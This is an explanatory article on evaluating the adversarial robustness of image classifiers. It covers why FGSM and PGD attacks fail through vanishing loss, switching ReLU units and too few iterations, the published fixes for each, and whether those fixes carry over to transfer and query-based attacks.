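# Do fixes for white-box gradient attacks carry over to transfer and query-based attacks?

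## Attacks with and without access to a model's gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and the alteration that fools it can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers build adversarial examples partly to test models. If a serious search through slightly altered versions of a picture finds none that the model misclassifies, that is some evidence that the model's answer on the picture is robust. The standard searches are gradient attacks, which compute how the model's error changes with each pixel and then change the pixels in the direction that increases the error.

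A search like this can fail to find an adversarial example for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three such reasons in ordinarily trained networks and proposes a fix for each, called a "compensation method". The paper mainly considers an attacker who can read the gradients of the target, the model whose robustness is in question. Many attackers can't do this. Some construct their adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model that they have in full, and then try them on the target. Others only send inputs to the target and study its outputs. Whether a fix carries over to these attackers depends on where, if anywhere, the attack uses a gradient.

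### The loss, the budget and two gradient attacks

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1) and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z = f(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class $t$:

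$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_t = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j - z_t}\Big)$$

The last form shows that the loss depends only on the gaps between logits. The gap between the largest and second-largest logits is the logit margin. When the model is right by a wide margin, every exponential in the sum is tiny and the loss is very close to zero, sometimes so close that its gradient no longer guides an attack.

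The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to the picture, measured in a stated norm: $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. An $L_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Lee and Chandrakasan mostly used $L_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which are four and eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, and $L_2$ budgets of 0.5 and 1.0.

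Attacking the model then means finding the point within the budget where the loss is highest. For a deep network that is a hard problem to solve exactly, so attacks approximate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

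Every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can do much harm by starting with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average size $m$, the best perturbation shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves further. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the score can shift by about $96m$. Real networks aren't linear, but they were linear enough in 2014 for one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to make a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits from MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals.

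Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(s)}))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it, and the first point is usually a random point near $x$. For an $L_2$ budget, both attacks replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. (An intermediate version, R-FGSM, uses half the budget for a random step and the other half for one gradient step.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other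 attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

### Why adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound

The figure that comes out of such a test is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write it, for a classifier $C$, an attack $\mathcal{A}$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, as

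$$\mathrm{Acc}(C, \mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon,p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon,p}(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Note that the attack is part of the formula. An input is truly robust if the model classifies it correctly and no change within the budget alters that. Such an input survives every attack. But an input also survives if an adversarial example exists and the attack missed it, so the survivors are the robust inputs plus the misses. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the robust share, and adding another attack to the test can lower the figure but never raise it.

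The bound's looseness varies widely. Lee and Chandrakasan checked it in 2020 on a small MNIST network, using an exact but computationally demanding method to find the true robustness. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ in $L_\infty$, 52.40% of inputs were robust. Plain PGD gave 54.96% and PGD with the fixes gave 54.09%, so the bound was tight for this network, which had been trained to be provably robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that combines a network's intermediate readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, the defended model kept 61.8% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Attacks designed for this defence reduced the same model's accuracy to 10.9% with the same budget. An attack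 gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if it stays within the budget, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of their evaluation because a bug had allowed perturbations ten times too large.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and it is weakest when the model exhibits gradient masking.

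Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. The gradients may be too small, too noisy or misdirected, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts this as masking whether or not the model's designer intended it. Masking was common among published defences at the time. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences that claimed white-box robustness at one large machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on a form of it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that masking is also hard to rule out, because the right attack may not have been found yet.

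### Three kinds of attacker

A white-box attacker has the target's architecture, parameters and gradients, so FGSM and PGD use the target's own gradient. If something has made that gradient unreliable, a fix corrects what the attack follows, and any benefit appears directly as lower adversarial accuracy.

A transfer attack uses the same formulas but computes the gradient on a surrogate model. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) assumes a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate but cannot query the target or see its parameters or gradients. The attacker still needs a plausible stand-in for the target, which Lee and Chandrakasan obtained by training the surrogate on the same dataset. A fix in this setting changes only the surrogate's gradient, so it has something to repair only if the surrogate has the failure in question.

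Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. A change that strengthens an attack on the model it was built on can also weaken it on other models, so white-box gains alone don't show how the change will affect transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran single-step FGSM and a ten-step iterated version on ResNet-50, a common image network, with $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The single step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the iterated attack on 99.6%. When the same images were tested on VGG-16, another common network, the single step succeeded on 54.6% and the iterated attack on 36.5%. The single step also did better against all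 eleven of the other models and defences in the comparison.

A query-based attacker can send inputs to the target and learn from the outputs. Score-based attacks use the class scores, while label-only attacks see only the predicted class. Many score-based attacks still follow a gradient, which they estimate from the outputs. Dong and colleagues tested several of these in 2019, including ZOO, NES and SPSA. ZOO changes one coordinate at a time by a small amount and divides the resulting change in the attack's objective by that amount. NES and SPSA use fewer queries because they change many coordinates at once in random directions. The estimate can be quite crude, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which used 16 samples per gradient for most of its SPSA tests.

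Other attacks in the same benchmark never estimate a gradient. One learns a probability distribution over points near the input, so that a random draw is likely to be adversarial. The label-only Boundary attack takes a random walk along the border between two classes. A fix to how software computes gradients inside a network doesn't apply to these attacks. A score-based gradient estimate can still go wrong if the quantity it measures barely changes, but the fix then has to change what the attacker measures, because the attacker never backpropagates through the network.

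### When a surrogate's gradient works on the target

A transfer attack moves the input in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can also raise the target's loss, using only a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the input $x$, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss there. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $\delta \cdot g$.

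The attacker, who has only $\hat g$, picks the $\delta$ that maximises $\delta \cdot \hat g$. Under an $L_2$ budget that is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$, and substituting it gives

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the surrogate is the target, the cosine is 1 and the rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, the white-box value. The cosine is thus the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Of the three factors, the budget is fixed and the size of $g$ belongs to the target, which leaves the cosine as the only one that the choice of surrogate can influence.

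Under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker uses $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, and the sum splits according to whether the two gradients have the same sign at each pixel value:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \Big( \sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| \; - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i| \Big)$$

The attack's effect depends on how well the surrogate's gradient signs match the target's, with each pixel weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. Suppose an input has three pixel values and the target's gradient is $(3, -1, 2)$. If the surrogate has all three signs right, the target's loss rises by $3\varepsilon + 1\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 6\varepsilon$. If only the first sign is wrong, the rise is $-3\varepsilon + 1\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 0$, even though two of the three signs are correct. If only the second sign is wrong, the loss still rises by $3\varepsilon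 - 1\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 4\varepsilon$.

The sign rule also discards the sizes of the surrogate's gradient entries. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(-0.1, -1, 2)$, where the first entry has the wrong sign but is nearly zero. An $L_\infty$ attack moves the first pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction and gains nothing. An $L_2$ attack hardly moves it, and gains about $2.1\varepsilon$ out of a possible $3.7\varepsilon$. Small errors in small gradient entries therefore reduce the gain much more under $L_\infty$.

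Neither formula changes if the surrogate's gradient becomes ten times longer, since one divides by the length and the other keeps only the signs. On this account, a fix can help a transfer attack only if it brings the direction of the surrogate's gradient closer to that of the target's, so making a tiny gradient larger does nothing by itself. It may help if the gradient was so small that rounding errors had corrupted its direction, but the repair only makes $\hat g$ a more accurate gradient of the surrogate, which doesn't necessarily bring it closer to $g$.

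(One detail matters when applying this to networks that are very sure of themselves. Demontis and colleagues used a loss that is just the classifier's raw score with a sign attached. With cross-entropy, a confident target has a $g$ of almost zero, and the formula predicts almost no rise for any direction at all, including directions that lead to a misclassification. Using the logit margin in place of the loss avoids the problem, and the algebra is the same.)

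Demontis and colleagues tested the account in 2018 on fairly small models. In one experiment, the models classified handwritten eights and nines, and the target and surrogate were each trained on 5,900 images, with no overlap. Across pairs of models, which included support vector machines, logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers, a higher cosine had a statistically significant correlation with a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, which they attributed to smoother and more stable loss functions.

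For deep networks the approximation is less reliable, because the gradient changes between the clean image and the end of the attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the clean image, and the match with that gradient got worse as perturbations grew. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that a step in the FGSM direction tends to cross more of those pieces than a step in a random direction. PGD recomputes its gradient at each step, so the relevant alignment is along the whole path, but even there better alignment does not always mean better transfer. In tests on radar-signal classifiers, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compared two attacks using the same surrogate, and the one that transferred less well had gradients that were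 almost always better aligned with those of the targets.

Large perturbation budgets also make transfer results harder to interpret. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ an attack may succeed just by degrading the image, even if the models share no adversarial direction, so it uses 4/255 as its main setting.

A change that strengthens a transfer attack with one surrogate can weaken it with another. Jiang and Chen studied a popular addition to transfer attacks, which randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. Averaged over four ImageNet targets, it raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but cut it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples to resist them). They tentatively suggest that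 resizing makes the gradient less accurate by a similar amount on both surrogates, but that only the ordinary one has gradient noise for it to average out, which compensates for the lost accuracy.

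## Diagnosing and repairing a white-box attack that fails

The three failures that Lee and Chandrakasan identified occur in undefended networks, whereas Athalye and colleagues found masking in published defences. Their main example from 2020 is a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no penalty on large weights. It classifies 84.75% of clean test images correctly. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lowers that to 14.04%, and PGD with the same budget lowers it to 0.24%. Nearly all of the images still classified correctly after FGSM therefore have adversarial examples that FGSM missed.

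### Vanishing loss

The images that survive FGSM are the ones on which the network was most confident before the attack. In the 2020 measurements, their mean logit margin was 18.73, compared with 7.20 for the images on which FGSM succeeded, and their gradients had a mean length of 0.034, compared with 2.07.

To see what a margin of 18.73 does to the loss, keep only the true class and the runner-up, and ignore the other eight classes. The runner-up's probability is

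$$p_2 = \frac{e^{-18.73}}{1 + e^{-18.73}} \approx 7.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

and the true class has the rest, 0.9999999927. The cross-entropy loss is also about $7.3 \times 10^{-9}$. A tiny loss needn't be a problem in itself, since FGSM and PGD discard the gradient's length anyway. The trouble comes from rounding. Neural networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format, and adding anything below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 in that format gives exactly 1. So the computer stores the true class's probability as 1 whenever the margin exceeds about 16.6.

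The effect on the attack follows from the formula for the gradient, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_t - 1)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

In exact arithmetic, the true class's coefficient, $p_t - 1$, is $-7.3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the runner-up's, $p_2$, is $+7.3 \times 10^{-9}$, so a step along the gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises the runner-up's. In single precision, $p_t - 1$ becomes zero but $p_2$ does not, because the format can represent very small numbers but loses them when they are added to 1. The computed gradient then has a term for raising the runner-up's logit but none for lowering the true class's. FGSM keeps only the signs of this incomplete gradient and takes a full-sized step.

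One fix is to divide all the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the loss. This doesn't change which class has the largest logit. With $T = 10$, the margin becomes 1.873, the probabilities become 0.867 for the true class and 0.133 for the runner-up, and the loss rises to 0.143. Both coefficients are now far too large to round to zero. In the 2020 tests on the small network, this lowered adversarial accuracy under FGSM from 14.04% to 3.51%.

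A larger $T$ did slightly worse, with 4.40% at $T = 50$ and 4.51% at $T = 100$. This may be because all ten probabilities in the formula approach one tenth as $T$ grows, so the gradient gives equal weight to every wrong class, including those the image has no realistic chance of reaching within the budget.

The other fix is to target a wrong class. The attacker replaces the true class in the loss with the runner-up and takes steps that lower the loss. At a margin of 18.73, this new loss is about 18.73 and its gradient is almost exactly $\nabla_x(z_t - z_2)$, so a step against the gradient directly reduces the logit margin. Lee and Chandrakasan got 3.08% this way in 2020, the best result of any variant they tried on this network. Targeting a random class gave 4.20%, and targeting the least likely class gave 6.52%. Any misclassification counted as a success, whichever class the attack targeted.

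They also ran a control with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a 2017 method that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The attack succeeded on every image when its objective was built on logits. With a cross-entropy objective, it succeeded on 88.62%, and the images it missed had a loss of zero. Both runs used the same model and images, so the choice of objective caused the failures.

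Large margins are easy to produce. Doubling every entry of the last weight matrix doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Training also encourages large margins. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that no finite logits minimise the loss in adversarial training, which is cross-entropy on adversarial examples, and that this loss keeps falling as the margins go to infinity. This step of the proof needs only the form of cross-entropy, so the same holds for ordinary training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, works against this trend. In 2020, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, aiming at the runner-up lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 points on the small network without weight decay and by 4.48 points with it. On a version with four times as many neurons per layer, the drop was 19.48 points.

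The problem still appears in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that two of the architectures it tested for reading ballot marks, a simple convolutional network and ResNet-20, often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and returned zero gradients, which it attributes to floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that produced models with strong resistance to cross-entropy attacks but almost no accuracy when the attack used a loss based on ratios of logits.

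### Choosing the scale from the margin

A fixed $T = 10$ suits margins of around 20 but does little against neural level sets, a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence whose margins are mostly in the thousands. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the logit margin, becomes zero in single precision once $\Delta$ passes about 103. Even the runner-up's coefficient is then zero, and so is the whole gradient. Dividing a margin of 10,000 by ten leaves 1,000, still far above the threshold.

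Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the margin itself:

$$\ell_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \ell\Big(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\, y\Big)$$

The program treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so dividing by $\Delta$ only rescales. After the division, every correctly classified image has a margin of exactly $t$, however confident the network was. In 2023, Yu and Xu set $t = 1$ because they measured the smallest relative error near that value.

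Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived the best value instead and named the result T-MIFPE. Number the logits from largest to smallest and let $c = t/\Delta$. While the image is still correctly classified, the part of the gradient that closes the margin is

$$c\,(1 - p_1)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_1)$$

Suppose rounding can add an error of at most some fixed size. The relative error is then smallest where the coefficient $g(t) = c(1 - p_1)$ is largest, as the logit gradients don't depend on $t$. Write

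$$B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_1)}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_1)\, e^{c(z_j - z_1)}$$

so that $p_1 = 1/B$. Differentiating $g$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$g'(t) = \frac{B^2 - B + cS}{\Delta B^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B(B-1)}{-S}$$

This looks like a formula for $t^*$, but $B$ and $S$ both contain $t$, so it is an equation to solve numerically. (The 2025 derivation describes the numerator of $g'$ as linear in $t$, which overlooks this. A maximum exists all the same, because $g$ is positive and falls towards zero at both ends.) With two classes, $B = 1 + e^{-t}$ and $S = -\Delta e^{-t}$, and the equation reduces to

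$$t^* = 1 + e^{-t^*} \approx 1.28$$

If there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones are tied, the same derivation gives $t^* = 1 + 9e^{-t^*}$, so $t^*$ is about 2.10. T-MIFPE recomputes $t^*$ for each image at every step and uses a different rule once the image is misclassified.

The choice of $t$ has little effect near the optimum. In the two-class case, the coefficient is $0.278/\Delta$ at the optimum and $0.269/\Delta$ at $t = 1$, a difference of about 3%. Dividing a margin of 18.73 by ten, as in 2020, gives $0.250/\Delta$. Without rescaling the logits, the coefficient is about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}/\Delta$.

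The table shows adversarial accuracy (in %) from Yu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with 100 steps of PGD for each loss. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack on the same models.

| Training method | Data and budget | Cross-entropy | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.12 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.21 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
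| MMA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| MMA | MNIST, 0.3 | 95.09 | 94.80 | 91.40 |
| Fast adversarial training | MNIST, 0.3 | 86.82 | 86.59 | 82.93 |

Neural level sets is the clearest case of vanishing loss in the literature. Half of its apparent robustness was an artefact of the loss function. Any repair that avoids the exponentials exposes this, even a simple one. PGD on the plain logit margin reached 40.07%, slightly below T-MIFPE, and MIFPE with $t = 1$ reached 40.15%.

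The gain of about two points on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, is harder to explain by rounding. Its margins lie between about 2 and 10, far too small for the exponentials to round to zero. In 2023, Yu and Xu also repeated their PGD tests on a TRADES model in half, single and double precision and got nearly the same robustness each time. They concluded that extra precision doesn't solve the problem, but the result also suggests that rounding isn't the cause, since double precision should have removed most of the rounding errors. It seems more likely that rescaling helps here by changing the mix of classes in the gradient. With only two classes, rescaling would change just the gradient's length, but with ten it also changes the direction, because it shifts weight between the runner-up and the other wrong classes. This is consistent with another of their experiments, in which the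 attack got stronger as they let more of the ten logits contribute to the gradient.

Croce and Hein took a different route in 2020 with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The loss is a ratio. Its numerator is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true class's logit, and its denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales both equally, so the loss stays the same, and it has no exponentials to underflow. It needs at least three classes, so a two-class model such as a ballot reader needs a modified version.

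AutoAttack combines four attacks: PGD with automatic step sizes on cross-entropy, the same attack on a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, a white-box search for the smallest adversarial perturbation, and Square Attack, a score-based attack with 5,000 queries. Its developers ran it in 2020 on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Adversarial accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

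That makes AutoAttack a good reference point for the repairs. T-MIFPE leaves accuracy 3.4 and 3.7 points higher than AutoAttack does on the two MNIST models in the table, and 7.3 points higher on the CIFAR-10 model with MMA training, a method that pushes images away from the decision boundary. The gap could come from AutoAttack's extra computation (at least 4,900 steps, against 100) or from failures that no choice of scale can repair. AutoAttack's figure is also an upper bound on robust accuracy. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts, and it outperformed AutoAttack in a test on 24 defences.

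### Units that switch under perturbation

The second failure in the 2020 paper comes from ReLU units and max pooling, not the loss. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose input is negative passes no gradient back, so the gradient doesn't reflect the effect the unit will have on the prediction if the perturbation pushes its input above zero. Max pooling has the same weakness because it outputs the largest value in a small window and sends the whole gradient to that value, but a perturbation can make a different value the largest.

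ReLU and max-pooling units often switch during an attack. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied FGSM with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ to their small network in 2020, 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units switched.

The fix leaves the network's forward pass alone and changes only the backward pass, where the gradient is computed. Athalye and colleagues had developed this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), to attack defences with components that have no useful derivative. Here it replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

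$$\text{softplus}(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + e^{2u}\big), \qquad \text{softplus}'(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2u}}$$

A unit with input $-0.1$ has derivative 0 under ReLU and 0.45 under softplus, so a unit that a small change could switch on now contributes to the gradient. At $-1$ the softplus derivative is 0.12, and it approaches zero as the input becomes more negative. $L_p$-norm pooling, $(\sum_i |a_i|^p)^{1/p}$, replaces max pooling, usually with $p = 5$. If the two largest values in a window are 1.0 and 0.9 and the others are zero, max pooling gives them derivatives of 1 and 0, while $L_5$ pooling gives about 0.69 and 0.45.

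The gains are mostly small and depend on how far the attack moves in one step. The largest gain in the main 2020 results was for FGSM with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ on a 28-layer wide residual network (WRN-28) for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The network's accuracy under attack fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. PGD on the same network improved by 0.27 points. PGD takes small steps, so few units switch between one gradient and the next.

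Smoothing also overlaps with the fix for vanishing loss. On an unregularised WRN-28 for CIFAR-10, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, smoothing alone lowered accuracy under PGD from 22.58% to 15.78%, while fixing the vanishing loss alone lowered it to zero. The smoothing here used ELU, another smooth substitute for ReLU, which often beat softplus when smoothing was the only fix. For FGSM on the same network, combining the fixes did help. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, accuracy was 21.90% at baseline, 11.34% with the vanishing-loss fix and 5.94% with both.

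### Too few iterations

Some networks look robust only because the attack stops too early. In 2020 Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WRN-28 with excessive weight decay, multiplying the penalty by ten every 40 epochs. They attacked it with PGD under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, with the other two fixes in place. Its adversarial accuracy was 7.11% after five steps, against 0.12% for a network without regularisation, but fell below 0.1% after 100 steps.

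The simple remedy is to run more steps. For large networks that can be expensive, so the 2020 paper looks for a better starting point. PGD runs that succeeded tended to start where the loss and the gradient were growing quickly, which suggests starting in a direction of high curvature. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains this information, and its top eigenvector is the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. Computing $H$ in full would cost too much, but its product with a random unit vector $d$ needs only two gradients:

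$$H d \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x + \delta d) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{H d}{\|H d\|_2}$$

Multiplying by $H$ scales each eigenvector component of $d$ by its eigenvalue. If $d$ contains equal parts of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 1, then $Hd$ contains ten times as much of the first as of the second. One multiplication only roughly approximates the top eigenvector, but PGD can start from $x + \varepsilon u$ instead of a random point.

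The alternative start uses BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the inverse of the Hessian from differences between gradients. A single update gives an approximate Newton direction, $H^{-1}\nabla_x \ell$. This also requires two extra gradient computations, and it uses more memory because it stores the whole matrix, which has over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

Both starts helped when the total computation was the same. With five back-propagations, plain PGD took five steps and left 7.11%. Starting along the eigenvector left room for only three steps but lowered the figure to 4.82%, and the BFGS start lowered it to 3.60%. Both figures are still far above what 100 steps of plain PGD achieve.

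Croce and Hein addressed slow convergence with Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. In 2020 they compared it with ordinary PGD on 43 models, most of which came from work on defences. With cross-entropy, average adversarial accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching ordinary PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 50.47%, and using both changes lowered it to 48.53%. On these models, changing the loss therefore reduced accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

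### The cascade of fixes

An evaluator doesn't know in advance which failure a network has, so Lee and Chandrakasan apply the fixes in a cascade. They run the baseline attack on every image, then run each later stage only on the images the network still classifies correctly. For FGSM, the later stages are the vanishing-loss fix, the smoothing fix, and then both together. For PGD, they are the curvature-based start, the vanishing-loss fix, those two combined, and then all three fixes. An image counts as correctly classified only if every stage fails on it.

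Each stage of the cascade is another attempt, so the cascade could lower adversarial accuracy even if the fixes were useless. The baseline PGD attack therefore gets five random starts, one for each stage of the cascade, and each attempt uses nine back-propagations. On some networks this baseline does better than the cascade, which means that extra random starts helped more than the fixes did. FGSM has no random start to repeat, so its baseline gets one attempt while the cascade gets four, and the extra attempts may explain part of FGSM's larger gains.

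The next table gives the 2020 results for WRN-28 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows adversarial accuracy (%) under the baseline attack and then the compensated attack.

| Training | FGSM, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | PGD, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | PGD, $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 21.90 → 5.94 | 0.02 → 0 | 21.47 → 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 31.47 → 20.31 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| Spectral normalisation | 31.50 → 9.86 | 7.50 → 2.25 | 21.52 → 4.45 |
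| Input-gradient penalty | 24.93 → 23.18 | 12.80 → 12.79 | 19.55 → 19.51 |
| Adversarial training | 67.62 → 66.46 | 65.58 → 64.82 | 65.56 → 64.98 |

Under the baseline $L_2$ attack, the network without regularisation seems far more robust than the one with weight decay (21.47% against 0.07%). With the fixes, neither has meaningful robustness. The adversarially trained network loses about a point at most, so its robustness doesn't depend on the attack failing. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, is somewhere in between on this architecture. On the small network with spectral normalisation from the same study, the fixes lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.02 points.

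### Comparisons that the fixes overturn

Such errors matter most when researchers compare models, because a failure can affect one model more than another. Several earlier studies had reported that wider networks are more robust. In 2020 Lee and Chandrakasan trained versions of their small network at widths from 1 to 16 times the original, all with weight decay, and attacked them with PGD under an $L_2$ budget of 1.0. The widest network's adversarial accuracy was 10.14 points higher than the narrowest's. After the fixes for vanishing loss and non-differentiability, the gap fell to 0.41 points. Vanishing loss had weakened the attack more on wider networks, which made them look more robust.

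This doesn't hold everywhere. On SVHN the differences between widths were smaller to begin with, and the fixes sometimes increased them.

Another experiment pruned a large WRN-28 in rounds, each time removing a quarter of the remaining weights and retraining briefly, until 7.5% of the weights were left. Under baseline PGD, pruning seemed to destroy robustness when the network was trained without weight decay, as adversarial accuracy fell by more than 25 points. With weight decay, pruning seemed to add some robustness, and accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. Under the compensated attack, accuracy fell by only about one point without weight decay and rose by less than 0.4 with it. Without weight decay, the dense network had looked more robust than it was because its vanishing loss weakened baseline PGD, and pruning partly removed that problem. With weight decay, each round of retraining applied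 the penalty for more epochs, and the pruned network ended up needing more PGD steps, much like the network with excessive weight decay.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring the attack itself to find out what went wrong, as an alternative to running every fix on every model. It defines six indicators, each with a suggested repair.

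| What the evaluator observes | Likely failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient has zero length, or computing it returns an error | A non-differentiable component or numerical instability | Approximate the component in the backward pass, or use logits |
| The loss varies by 10% or more at random points very close to the image | Random or noisy gradients | Average the loss over random changes |
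| The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that isn't one | A bug in the attack's code | Return the best point found |
| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The example fools a surrogate but not the target | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every component in the attack |
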